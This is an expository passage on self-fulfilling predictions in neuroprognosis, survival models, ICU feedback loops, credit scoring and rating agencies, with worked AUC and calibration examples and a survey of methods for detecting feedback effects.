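Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients*, studied patients with many kinds of brain injury at a Paris hospital. A team of specialists gave each patient a good, uncertain or poor prognosis. Rohaut and colleagues calculated how accurate these were with and without the patients whose life support doctors had decided to withdraw. (They also left out a few for whom the decision was unknown.)

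| Kinds of test used | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, withdrawal cases left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than six | 66% | 50% |
| Six or more | 84% | 74% |

Leaving out the withdrawal cases lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Self-fulfilling prognoses probably explain some of this difference. But doctors are most likely to withdraw life support when the prognosis is clearly poor, so the remaining patients were probably harder to judge. The benefit of using more tests is better supported, since it appeared in both groups.

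### Waiting and combining tests

European guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before making a prognosis, and using several kinds of test. Waiting gives patients time to wake up and lets sedatives wear off, since sedation can make a patient seem more badly injured than they are. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which there were no false positives when any two kinds of test indicated a poor outcome.

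In Elmer and colleagues' study, half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Yet a quarter of the patients who had a good outcome took more than 91 hours to wake up. The patients who woke late may have had better test results than those who died, but a doctor who decides on the second day has much less chance of finding out whether a patient would wake up.

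Doctors don't always follow the guidelines. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most US patients die before anyone can make a reliable prognosis, and without the recommended tests. At the German hospital described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was uncertain. More warnings may not help much, since Elmer and colleagues also cite research finding that simply telling doctors about bias is ineffective.

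Some clinical trials now set stricter rules for making prognoses and withdrawing life support. Holgersson, Niemelä and colleagues (2025), in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, describe part of STEPCARE, an international trial with a planned enrolment of 3,500 cardiac arrest patients. After 72 hours, a doctor who does not know which treatment a patient received makes a prognosis. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, the plan for another part of the trial, adds that this doctor must not recommend whether to withdraw life support. Doctors may withdraw it earlier only in special cases, such as when they learn that the patient had refused it in advance.

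These rules keep a doctor's hopes for one of the treatments from affecting which patients live, and they reduce the risk of a hasty mistake. But they can't show whether a poor prognosis was correct, because the patient's own doctors can still act on it.

### A model that looks better as patients do worse

Statistical models that predict survival can cause the same problem. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

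To see what happens to the model's AUC, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 would survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 would survive that long if all received radiotherapy and 30 if none did.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
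|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 45% | 0.65 |

When a model sorts patients into just two groups, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors for whom it predicted the better outcome, and the share of those who died for whom it predicted the worse one. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the 110 survivors have slow tumours and 50 of the 90 patients who die have fast ones. The AUC is therefore

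(60/110 + 50/90) / 2 = 0.55.

After the change, 60 of the 90 survivors have slow tumours and 70 of the 110 patients who die have fast ones, so the AUC is

(60/90 + 70/110) / 2 = 0.65.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model seems to have improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. They call a model harmful if using it gives some group of patients worse outcomes than the previous policy did. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions. Their definition of self-fulfilling differs from King and Mertens's, which applies to a single prediction and depends on whether acting on it brought about the outcome.

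A rise or fall in AUC can accompany either benefit or harm, and van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to tell whether the result is benefit or harm.

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
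| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In each case, the treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so a rise in AUC means that group's outcomes have moved further from the other's. In the first row, which includes the radiotherapy example, the patients who lost their treatment already had the worse prognosis, so a larger gap means they are doing even worse. In the second row, the patients who gained a treatment already had the better prognosis, so a larger gap means the treatment helped them.

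A model can have a high AUC at the start and still lead to harm. If a treatment never makes any group worse off, and doctors reserve it for patients predicted to do well, the AUC cannot fall, however good or bad the model was. When everyone used to get the treatment, a hospital that watches only the AUC will therefore get no warning, even if patients are dying because they no longer receive it. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models could arise even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

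Hospitals use prognoses this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that would probably be futile. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone. Most hospitals have treated some patients and not others, so they could not simply look up the answer in the table.

### When calibration stays the same

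Calibration can reveal a change that the AUC does not show. The radiotherapy model would have been well calibrated on the old records if it had predicted 60 per cent survival for patients with slow tumours and 50 per cent for those with fast ones. Once patients with fast tumours stopped getting radiotherapy, only 30 per cent of them survived, so the 50 per cent prediction became 20 percentage points too high.

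Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem about calibration, mentioned earlier, generalizes this. If a model is calibrated before doctors use it, its prediction for each group equals that group's old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the prediction also equals the new rate, so the two rates must be the same. For each group, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that

new rate − old rate = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment),

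where the change is 1 if the group gains the treatment, −1 if it loses it, and 0 if nothing changes. For fast tumours, this is −1 × 0.20, or a fall of 20 points. The theorem follows because the result is zero only if one of the two factors is zero.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is "useless for decision-making". That is too strong if the treatment has drawbacks the model doesn't predict. Suppose the hospital had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60 and 50 per cent, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't extend their lives.

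The theorem also doesn't protect patients if the hospital responds to poor calibration by updating the model. After the harmful change, the developers could lower the prediction for fast tumours from 50 to 30 per cent. If the hospital then kept the same policy, the updated model would stay well calibrated, even though radiotherapy would have saved another 20 of every 100 patients with fast tumours.

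### Intensive-care models that learn from their own effects

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how repeated updates could make such a problem worse. Its example is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The treatment is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival.

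Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance of survival. Doctors follow the model and don't offer these patients ECMO, so they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts that no such patients will survive.

Doctors might also miss a medical advance. Suppose better ECMO machines would now save 40 per cent of these patients. The hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because none of these patients would have received ECMO. The model would keep predicting zero survival, and the deaths would keep matching the prediction.

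The retraining makes this an outcome feedback loop. A credibility feedback loop could also develop, because doctors would see that every patient they turned away died, as predicted. They might then trust the model enough to stop making exceptions for patients who seemed likely to benefit.

The percentages in this example are hypothetical. The intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues used real patient records, but the extra deaths were simulated. The evidence about actual patients comes from research on coma and brain injury, and even there the number of lost recoveries is an estimate. Measurements may be lacking partly because researchers don't have to look for these effects. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to say how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments might affect its later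 performance.

Some models give warnings that help doctors prevent the predicted outcome, like the earlier one for hospital returns. For these models, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often doctors follow the warnings. If doctors usually follow them, a fall in accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers a partial remedy for models trained on deaths that their own predictions helped to cause. Developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced, and more to cases where doctors did not have the prediction or continued treatment despite it. This leaves less data, and in the ECMO example it would leave none from the years when doctors followed the model, unless some had ignored it and treated a transplant patient anyway.

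## Credit scoring: terms that raise the risk they price

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. FICO scores, the best known in the United States, range from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Lenders use scores to decide whom to accept. They also use them to decide how much interest to charge, which economists call risk-based pricing. Edelberg (2003), in *Risk-based Pricing of Interest Rates in Household Loan Markets*, found that US lenders increasingly set rates this way in the mid-1990s, and that the extra interest people paid for each unit of risk grew.

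Suppose a lender offers three-year loans of $10,000. It rejects applicants who score below 580, charges 25 per cent a year to those who score from 580 to 659, and charges everyone else 10 per cent. The monthly payment is $398 at the higher rate and $323 at the lower one. A borrower charged the higher rate who could have managed $323 might miss payments at $398, and the lender would record a default by someone with a poor score. The lender would also have no repayment records for applicants who scored below 580, because they never got a loan. Fybish and Susnjak point out that both effects can carry over into the data lenders use to train their next model.

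### Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved

Lenders want a score that works for everyone who applies, but they have repayment records only for the people they accepted, which is the selective labels problem again. They try to fill this gap with reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. One analyst might assume that they would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with similar incomes and debts, while another might assume that they would have defaulted more often, since the lender had some reason to turn them down.

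Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 700 of them, and 35 default. If 15 per cent of the 300 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 would be 8 per cent. If 30 per cent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, it would be 12.5 per cent. The lender's records are consistent with both assumptions, and with any overall rate from 3.5 per cent (if every rejected applicant would have repaid) to 33.5 per cent (if none would have).

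To find out which assumption is closer, the lender would have to lend to some of the people it normally rejects. If it chose 60 of them at random and 9 defaulted, the best estimate of their default rate would be 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 26 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the range but require more loans that the lender expects to lose money on.

Credit bureaus can sometimes show whether a rejected applicant repaid a different lender, but that lender may have charged a much higher rate. If the rate affects repayment, whether a person "would have repaid" depends on the terms of the loan. An online textbook chapter, *Causal Inference in Credit Scoring*, similarly distinguishes an applicant's probability of default from the effect of the lender's decision on what the applicant does.

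### Does a higher rate cause default?

The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale argued in *The Scored Society* (2014) that a credit score can help cause the money problems it is supposed to predict. A bad score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely. They also argued that if discrimination lowers some people's scores, those people will find it harder to pay their bills, and later scoring models will treat their late payments as neutral evidence of risk.

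The argument is plausible, but the support for its first claim is a 2008 law article that makes the same argument about banks' loan terms without measuring the effect. Comparing default rates at high and low interest rates would not show whether high rates cause defaults, because lenders charge more to people they expect to default, and people already in trouble may be more willing to accept an expensive loan.

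Cuesta and Sepúlveda (2019) found that after Chile tightened its cap on interest rates, rates fell and borrowers became less likely to default. But the number of loans in the affected part of the market fell by 19 per cent. Lenders may have stopped lending to the riskiest people, which could have lowered the default rate even if cheaper loans didn't make anyone more likely to repay.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two explanations with an experiment at a South African lender that usually charged about 200 per cent a year. The lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients, offering each a randomly chosen rate. After approving an applicant, it sometimes revealed a second, lower rate, also chosen at random. Karlan and Zinman measured the effect of the rate itself by comparing applicants who had accepted the same offer but ended up with different rates. They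 measured the effect of sorting by comparing applicants who paid the same final rate but had responded to different offers.

The interest rate had a small or uncertain effect on repayment. Karlan and Zinman's estimates imply that the average discount, 3.5 percentage points a month, would reduce the number of accounts sent to debt collection by about 3 per cent, the months borrowers spent in arrears by about 10 per cent, and the overdue share of their debt by about 19 per cent. Only the estimate for months in arrears was even marginally significant. People who had responded to higher offers also seemed to repay slightly less well, but chance could explain that too.

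Karlan and Zinman found a clearer effect when they promised randomly chosen borrowers that their discount would apply to future loans for a year if they repaid on time. These borrowers defaulted 13 to 21 per cent less than average. People who expect a bad score to keep their rates high whatever they do may therefore have less reason to repay, even if they can afford the current loan.

These were small loans, typically for four months, to people who had repaid the lender before. A much larger experiment in Mexico followed credit card customers for longer.

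### A credit card experiment in Mexico

From March 2007 to May 2009, a Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 of its existing cardholders an annual interest rate of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent and a minimum monthly payment of 5 or 10 per cent of what they owed. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) uses official employment records for these cardholders to compare the effects of these terms with the effect of losing a job.

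| Change | Period | Effect on the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate of 15% instead of 45% | 26 months of the experiment | 2.5 points lower |
| Minimum payment of 10% instead of 5% | 26 months of the experiment | 0.8 points higher |
| Minimum payment of 10% instead of 5% | After the experiment | 1 point lower |
| Losing a job | 18 months after the loss | 7.6 points higher |

About 19 per cent of cardholders defaulted during the experiment, so cutting the interest rate by two thirds prevented roughly one default in eight. Officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted, on average, that the default rate would fall by 8.6 percentage points. The lower interest rate had no effect on default during the experiment among the newest customers, who defaulted most often.

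These results support the direction of Citron and Pasquale's claim, but they suggest that higher rates alone add little to a score's apparent accuracy. Suppose a lender sorts customers into "good" and "bad" by tossing a coin, then charges the good ones 15 per cent interest and the bad ones 45 per cent. If the Mexican result applies, about 16.5 per cent of the good customers and 19 per cent of the bad ones will default. The coin will have an AUC of about 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the earlier formula for a tool with no skill, e would be about 0.03, compared with 0.30 in the patrol example.

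How long a customer had held the card was more informative. Of those who had held it for 6 to 11 months when the experiment began, 36 per cent defaulted, compared with 18 per cent of those who had held it for at least two years. If the two groups were the same size, that would give an AUC of about 0.61. The bank assigned interest rates at random, so a difference in rates should not explain the gap. Scores that use many such facts probably measure real differences in risk.

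But a bad score can affect more than one card. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that each loss of 1,000 pesos over 18 months, whether from card terms or unemployment, raised the default rate by 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points. If a bad score cost someone 10,000 pesos across all their debts, and the effect grew in proportion, their chance of default would rise by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points.

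Citron and Pasquale discuss how some employers also check applicants' credit histories. Being turned down for a job is different from losing one, but both leave a person with less income to pay their debts. The effect of unemployment in Mexico suggests that a score could increase the risk of default more by keeping someone out of work than by raising the rate on a single card. Neither experiment tested this, and neither included people the lenders would have rejected, who may be more vulnerable to high rates.

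### Telling people how an algorithm scored them

A score might also affect repayment by changing what people think others expect of them. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this in an online experiment in which 566 participants played borrowers. An investor could keep 10 units of money or hand them over. If the investor handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount, including nothing.

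Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves. In some groups, a machine learning model used the answers to predict whether each person would return more than 10 units. Participants in these groups chose how much they would return under each possible prediction before they learned the real one. This let Bauer and Gill see how people would respond to a prediction the model had not made.

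| What borrowers knew | Average return after a favourable prediction | Average return after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, which the investor had seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The prediction, which the investor had not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |

A separate group of borrowers who received no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. Both kinds of prediction therefore moved borrowers' behaviour towards what the model had predicted.

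Bauer and Gill think the prediction acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little. Returns were especially low when an investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers in this case could also tell themselves that the investor did not expect much back. When asked, these borrowers guessed that the investor expected about 6 units, compared with nearly 13 in the group without predictions. In groups where the predictions came from human experts instead, borrowers returned 12.03 units to an investor who had ignored an unfavourable prediction, perhaps because they saw the investment as a kindness.

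The predictions mainly changed behaviour when they were wrong. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to identify people who would normally return a generous amount. These people returned 13.73 units on average without a prediction, but 9.49 after an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen. Among less generous people, a favourable prediction raised the average from 9.41 to 12.46. The model's AUC was 0.567 in the group that received no predictions and 0.603 in the group where borrowers and investors both knew them.

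This small improvement could still change how much investors rely on the model. An investor who ignored an unfavourable prediction would get back 9.13 units on average and lose money, even though similar borrowers would have returned enough for a profit without any prediction. Bauer and Gill suggest that even sceptical investors might start relying on the model after finding that following it seemed profitable, which would be a credibility feedback loop. They did not test this, because each borrower played only once and the investors had made their choices in an earlier study.

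The effect would probably be weaker for real loans. Participants earned 10 cents for each unit they kept and faced no penalty for returning nothing, whereas a borrower who defaults may face debt collectors or a court. Asking people to respond to both predictions may also have encouraged them to give different answers.

### When a rating agency downgrades a firm

Credit ratings of firms show clearly how a predictor's reputation can grow from the effects of its own predictions. Rating agencies judge how likely firms are to default, and investors take the ratings seriously because the agencies have a record of being right. If an agency downgrades a firm, lenders may charge it higher interest, and some loan contracts raise the rate automatically. The extra interest can cause the firm to default, which makes the agency look right. The economist Gustavo Manso published a model of this process in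 2013.

An invented example, simpler than Manso's model, shows how two very different ratings can both be accurate. Suppose a firm's income next year is equally likely to be anywhere between $4 million and $24 million, and the firm defaults if it can't cover its interest. With a "safe" rating, it owes $5 million in interest. With a "risky" rating, it owes $12 million. Its chance of default is therefore

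(5 − 4) / 20 = 5 per cent

if the agency rates it safe, and

(12 − 4) / 20 = 40 per cent

if the agency rates it risky. If "safe" means a 5 per cent chance of default and "risky" means 40 per cent, the agency will be right whichever rating it gives.

If the agency rates 100 such firms, on average 40 will default after a "risky" rating and 5 after a better one, and its record will look equally good in both cases. A record of accurate "risky" ratings would not show that 35 of the 40 firms that defaulted would have survived with a better rating.

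Competition between agencies may not correct this. Suppose a second agency rates the same firms safe, but lenders set their rates by whichever rating is worse. About 40 of the 100 firms will then default, so the second agency will seem to have badly underestimated the risk. To protect its reputation, it might start giving harsher ratings too. Manso concluded that competition could lead to more downgrades and more defaults, and that agencies should consider a rating's effect on a firm's survival as well as its accuracy.

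Two accurate ratings are possible only if lenders respond strongly enough to the rating. If a risky rating raised the firm's interest bill to just $6 million, its chance of default would be 10 per cent, and a prediction of 40 per cent would be wrong. A downgrade may also have little effect if lenders already know about the firm's troubles and have raised its rate. The model shows that a rating can make itself accurate, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real downgrades.

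### What a good record across lenders proves

Lenders defend credit scores by pointing out that the scores predict default at many lenders and over long periods. This is good evidence that their accuracy is not due to luck or to the quirks of one bank's customers, because a score that was accurate for either reason should fail elsewhere.

The history of credit scoring also supports their case. According to Citron and Pasquale, the company now called FICO began selling its scores in 1956, decades before the spread of risk-based pricing that Edelberg describes. If scores ranked borrowers well when lenders charged everyone they accepted much the same rate, differences in interest rates cannot explain that early accuracy.

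A good record since then is harder to interpret. If most lenders use similar scores and charge low-scoring people more, tests at different lenders will all include any defaults that the higher rates cause, so agreement between the tests would not reveal the problem. Citron and Pasquale cite the economist Amar Bhidé's argument that a nationwide score replaced the varied judgement of local loan officers. They say that lenders' increasingly similar methods failed together when economic conditions changed before the 2008 financial crisis.

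A good record also doesn't show that each person's score is right. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of people had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main US credit bureaus. In the earlier loan example, someone with a score of 640 from one bureau and 690 from another would pay $398 or $323 a month, depending on which bureau the lender used. Citron and Pasquale consider such gaps a sign that scores are often arbitrary. But bureaus may hold different information about the same person, and scores that differ between bureaus can still rank a large population fairly well.

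A lender's record also can't show whether its prices are justified. Suppose 16.5 per cent of a group of borrowers would default on cheap loans and 19 per cent on expensive ones. A lender that offers the group only expensive loans will see 19 per cent default and may cite this to defend the high interest rate, although the rate caused some of the defaults. A machine-learned score trained on these loans can make the same mistake. The model may learn to associate default with any characteristic that led lenders to charge people more, even if its training data leaves out the interest rates.

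Under the international Basel rules, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must regularly compare the default rates they predicted for each grade of borrower with the actual rates. This is a sensible test of whether a bank has set aside enough money, which is mainly what the rules are designed to check. But a bank whose high interest rates caused some of the defaults could still pass if its model had predicted them.

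Citron and Pasquale want the US Federal Trade Commission to have access to scoring systems so that it can test them for unfairness. With that access, the commission could find out whether a model penalizes people for something irrelevant. In a case they describe, the commission took action against a credit card company over a model that penalized customers for using their cards to pay for things such as personal counselling. But the commission could not tell from a model's code alone whether a bad score causes default, because that depends on how lenders respond to the score.

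The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its rule on feedback loops will therefore cover credit models that keep learning while in use, but not fixed scoring formulas.

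## How to detect accuracy that the system's own use has produced

A record of correct predictions can't show how many would have come true if nobody had acted on them. To find out, an investigator needs cases in which the prediction did not determine the response. Experiments create such cases deliberately. Without one, the investigator has to search existing records for cases that arose by accident and rely on assumptions that are harder to check.

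### Hiding predictions

A developer can run a new predictor silently before launch, storing its predictions without showing them to decision-makers and later comparing them with the outcomes. This measures no-action accuracy directly. If the police had run the useless patrol tool silently, they would have recorded crime in about 20 per cent of the areas it flagged, the same rate as everywhere else.

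Silent running fails if decision-makers act on something else that makes the same prediction, as when doctors withdraw life support because of an older coma test. A silent run ends when people start using the predictor, so its results won't show whether the predictor later deteriorates, as Captain Deployment's software did.

After launch, an organization can keep testing a predictor by hiding its predictions for randomly chosen cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that did this with a child protection score in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, the software showed the teams the scores for a random selection of families and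 hid the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children.

Each family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. If a new coin toss had decided the group for every report, 94 per cent of families with four reports would have had a visible score at least once, leaving few families without one for comparison.

Among the children whose scores the teams never saw, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits for injuries and other possible signs of harm. So at least some of the score's accuracy did not come from teams acting on it.

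Showing the scores also reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, and the benefit seemed greatest among the fifth of children with the highest scores. As with the warnings about hospital returns, this success should make the score look less accurate among families whose scores the teams saw. Without the hidden group, evaluators could have mistaken that apparent drop in accuracy for a fault in the model.

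The hidden scores show how accurate the model was when nobody acted on the score. But the teams could still look up nearly all the family history that the model used, and they investigated about 30 per cent of reports. The trial therefore doesn't show how accurate the model would have been if nobody had acted on that information, or what would have happened if the agency had done nothing.

### Randomizing responses and predictions

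Hiding predictions measures a predictor's skill. Randomizing how people respond to predictions measures both that skill and how often the response produces the outcome. In the patrol example, suppose the police still use the software to list areas, but draw lots among all areas, listed or not, to decide which get extra patrols. The table gives the share of areas where the police would record a crime.

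| Areas | Extra patrols | Usual patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 44% | 20% |
| On the list, useless tool | 44% | 20% |
| On the list, skilled tool | 60.8% | 44% |

The lottery lets the police compare listed and unlisted areas that had the same patrols, and the difference between them disappears. Without it, they would compare 44 per cent with 20 per cent and conclude that a useless tool worked. The lottery also lets them compare areas with and without extra patrols to see how much the patrols add to the records.

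Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, randomize the predictions. A coin toss decides whether the decision-maker receives a positive or a negative prediction for each case. The investigator then checks with a chi-squared test whether the outcome rates in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Because the predictions are random, the groups start out alike on average, so such a difference is evidence that the predictions affected the outcomes. A real predictor's groups would probably differ even if nobody acted, because a good predictor separates cases that already differ.

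They also give a formula for the number of cases needed. If q₀ is the outcome rate after a negative prediction and q₁ the rate after a positive one, each group needs about

N = 3.841 × [2(q₀ + q₁) − (q₀ + q₁)²] / [2(q₀ − q₁)²]

cases. The figure 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5 per cent level. Because the formula divides by the squared difference between the rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

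At this sample size, the test will detect a real effect only about half the time. The formula gives the sample size at which an average result just reaches significance, and about half of results will fall below average. An investigator needs about twice as many cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
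|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 20% and 44% (the patrol example) | 30 | 60 |
| 16.5% and 19% (the Mexican interest rates) | 1,800 | 3,700 |
| 20% and 22% | 3,200 | 6,500 |

A police force could therefore discover the effect of its patrols within days, while a small lender might never discover the effect of its interest rates. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with the available cases. With 100 cases per group and a rate of 20 per cent in one of them, the test will usually miss a difference of less than about 12 percentage points.

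The simple version of the test assumes that the predictions affect everyone in a similar way. Suppose a warning spurs half of a school's pupils to work harder and discourages the other half, so that one half's pass rate rises by ten points and the other's falls by ten. The overall rate won't change, and the test won't detect either effect. Failing to find a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the predictions had no effect.

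The result also depends on how much people trust the predictor at the time. If the police acted on only 20 per cent of the positive predictions, the patrols would raise the rate of recorded crime from 20 to 24.8 per cent, and the test would need, by the formula, about 580 areas per group instead of 30. A test at launch could therefore miss an effect that becomes large as trust grows, so the investigator would need to repeat the test.

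Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made for studying such effects, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that they detected it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000. The study is a useful demonstration of the statistics, but an item's position on a page is not much like a prognosis or a credit score.

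### Adding a little noise

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a small random amount to each prediction before the system uses it. This is less disruptive than giving a search engine's users random results, which can't be done for long. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine displays likely news more prominently, people will click on it more, and the model will rate it as more likely to be news.

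Today's and tomorrow's predictions for the same page would be similar even without a loop, so their similarity isn't evidence of one. But the added noise comes from a random number generator, so it has no connection with the page. If pages that get a small boost from the noise today tend to get higher predictions tomorrow, the boost must have caused the rise.

In the simplest case, raising a published prediction by one unit raises the next one by γ units. The investigator can estimate γ by fitting a straight line to tomorrow's predictions plotted against today's noise. The estimate's standard error, a measure of its likely size of error, is approximately

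(natural variation in tomorrow's predictions) / (size of the noise × √n),

where n is the number of predictions, and both the variation and the noise are standard deviations. If the natural variation is ten times the noise, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of 0.1, and a million give 0.01. Halving the noise to make it less disruptive would require four times as many predictions. The investigator can reduce the natural variation by allowing for what today's prediction already reveals about tomorrow's.

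Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs, after adding artificial feedback with rules that raised some later values following a high prediction. They then added enough noise to change a prediction of 30 per cent to roughly 28 or 32 per cent, and recovered the general shape of the feedback. The trial shows that the method can find feedback of a realistic size, but it doesn't show that the search engine had any.

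The method detects an outcome feedback loop because it measures the effect on later predictions. To detect self-fulfilling predictions, an investigator could compare the noise in the predictions with the outcomes. This would work best if people respond to small changes in the prediction. If a doctor treats every risk above 50 per cent alike, a two-point change affects treatment only for patients whose predicted risk is close to 50 per cent.

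### Just above and just below a cut-off

Many organizations will not randomize anything, but their existing data can sometimes reveal the effect of a prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this is possible if a model sorts people into a few categories. People's underlying risk usually changes gradually around the cut-off between two categories, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably due to the category. The organization must have kept each person's prediction along with the outcome, and many datasets leave out the predictions.

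Each year, a model used by Wisconsin's education department labelled younger pupils as being at low, moderate or high risk of not finishing high school on time, and the department advised schools to help the high-risk pupils first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these labels with the graduation outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk pupils and under 70 per cent of the high-risk ones. The scores had an AUC of 0.80.

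Labelling could have produced some of this accuracy if teachers gave up on high-risk pupils. Pupils generally got the high-risk label if the model put their chance of graduating below about 75.5 per cent. Pupils at 75 and 76 per cent should be very similar, but only those at 75 per cent would get the label. Perdomo and colleagues used 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off and estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

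They emphasize that the label may have done no good. The same result is evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect. A 2-point fall could explain only a small part of the gap of more than 13 points between moderate-risk and high-risk pupils. At least near the cut-off, most of the model's accuracy probably came from real differences between pupils.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. It would fail if schools could adjust a pupil's data to get a particular label, or if another programme used the same cut-off. It could also miss an effect if schools responded to the exact score rather than the label, because pupils at 75 and 76 per cent would then get almost the same treatment. And it provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, whom a discouraging prediction might affect more.

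*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that Wisconsin ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without systematically collecting data on how schools responded. If the label had no effect, nobody can therefore tell whether the extra help failed or the pupils never received any. Perdomo and colleagues also describe an earlier trial of similar warnings in 73 schools, which found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

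### Comparing people who rely on the predictor differently

If some decision-makers follow a predictor less closely than others, an investigator can estimate what would happen if nobody followed it. Suppose two police districts use the same patrol tool. One sends extra patrols to every flagged area and records crime in 44 per cent of them. The other sends extra patrols to half of its flagged areas and records crime in 32 per cent of all its flagged areas. The hit rate is 12 points lower where half as many flagged areas get extra patrols, so with no extra patrols it should fall by another 12 points to 20 per cent, which is the base rate. The tool therefore probably has no skill.

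The calculation assumes that the flagged areas in both districts have the same underlying risk, and that the second district's choice of which areas to skip is unrelated to risk. If its officers skipped the half they knew to be completely quiet, the hit rate would be 29 per cent instead of 32, and the calculation would give 14 per cent. The tool would then look worse than useless, although only the officers' choices had changed.

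Decision-makers often go against a prediction because they know something relevant, as when doctors keep a patient on life support after seeing a hopeful sign. Differences between decision-makers can also distort a comparison. In the Colorado county, the workers on each child protection team changed from day to day, but not at random, so a comparison between teams might have confused the effect of the score with differences in the workers' experience or in the reports that came in on particular days.

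### Using an outcome that someone else records

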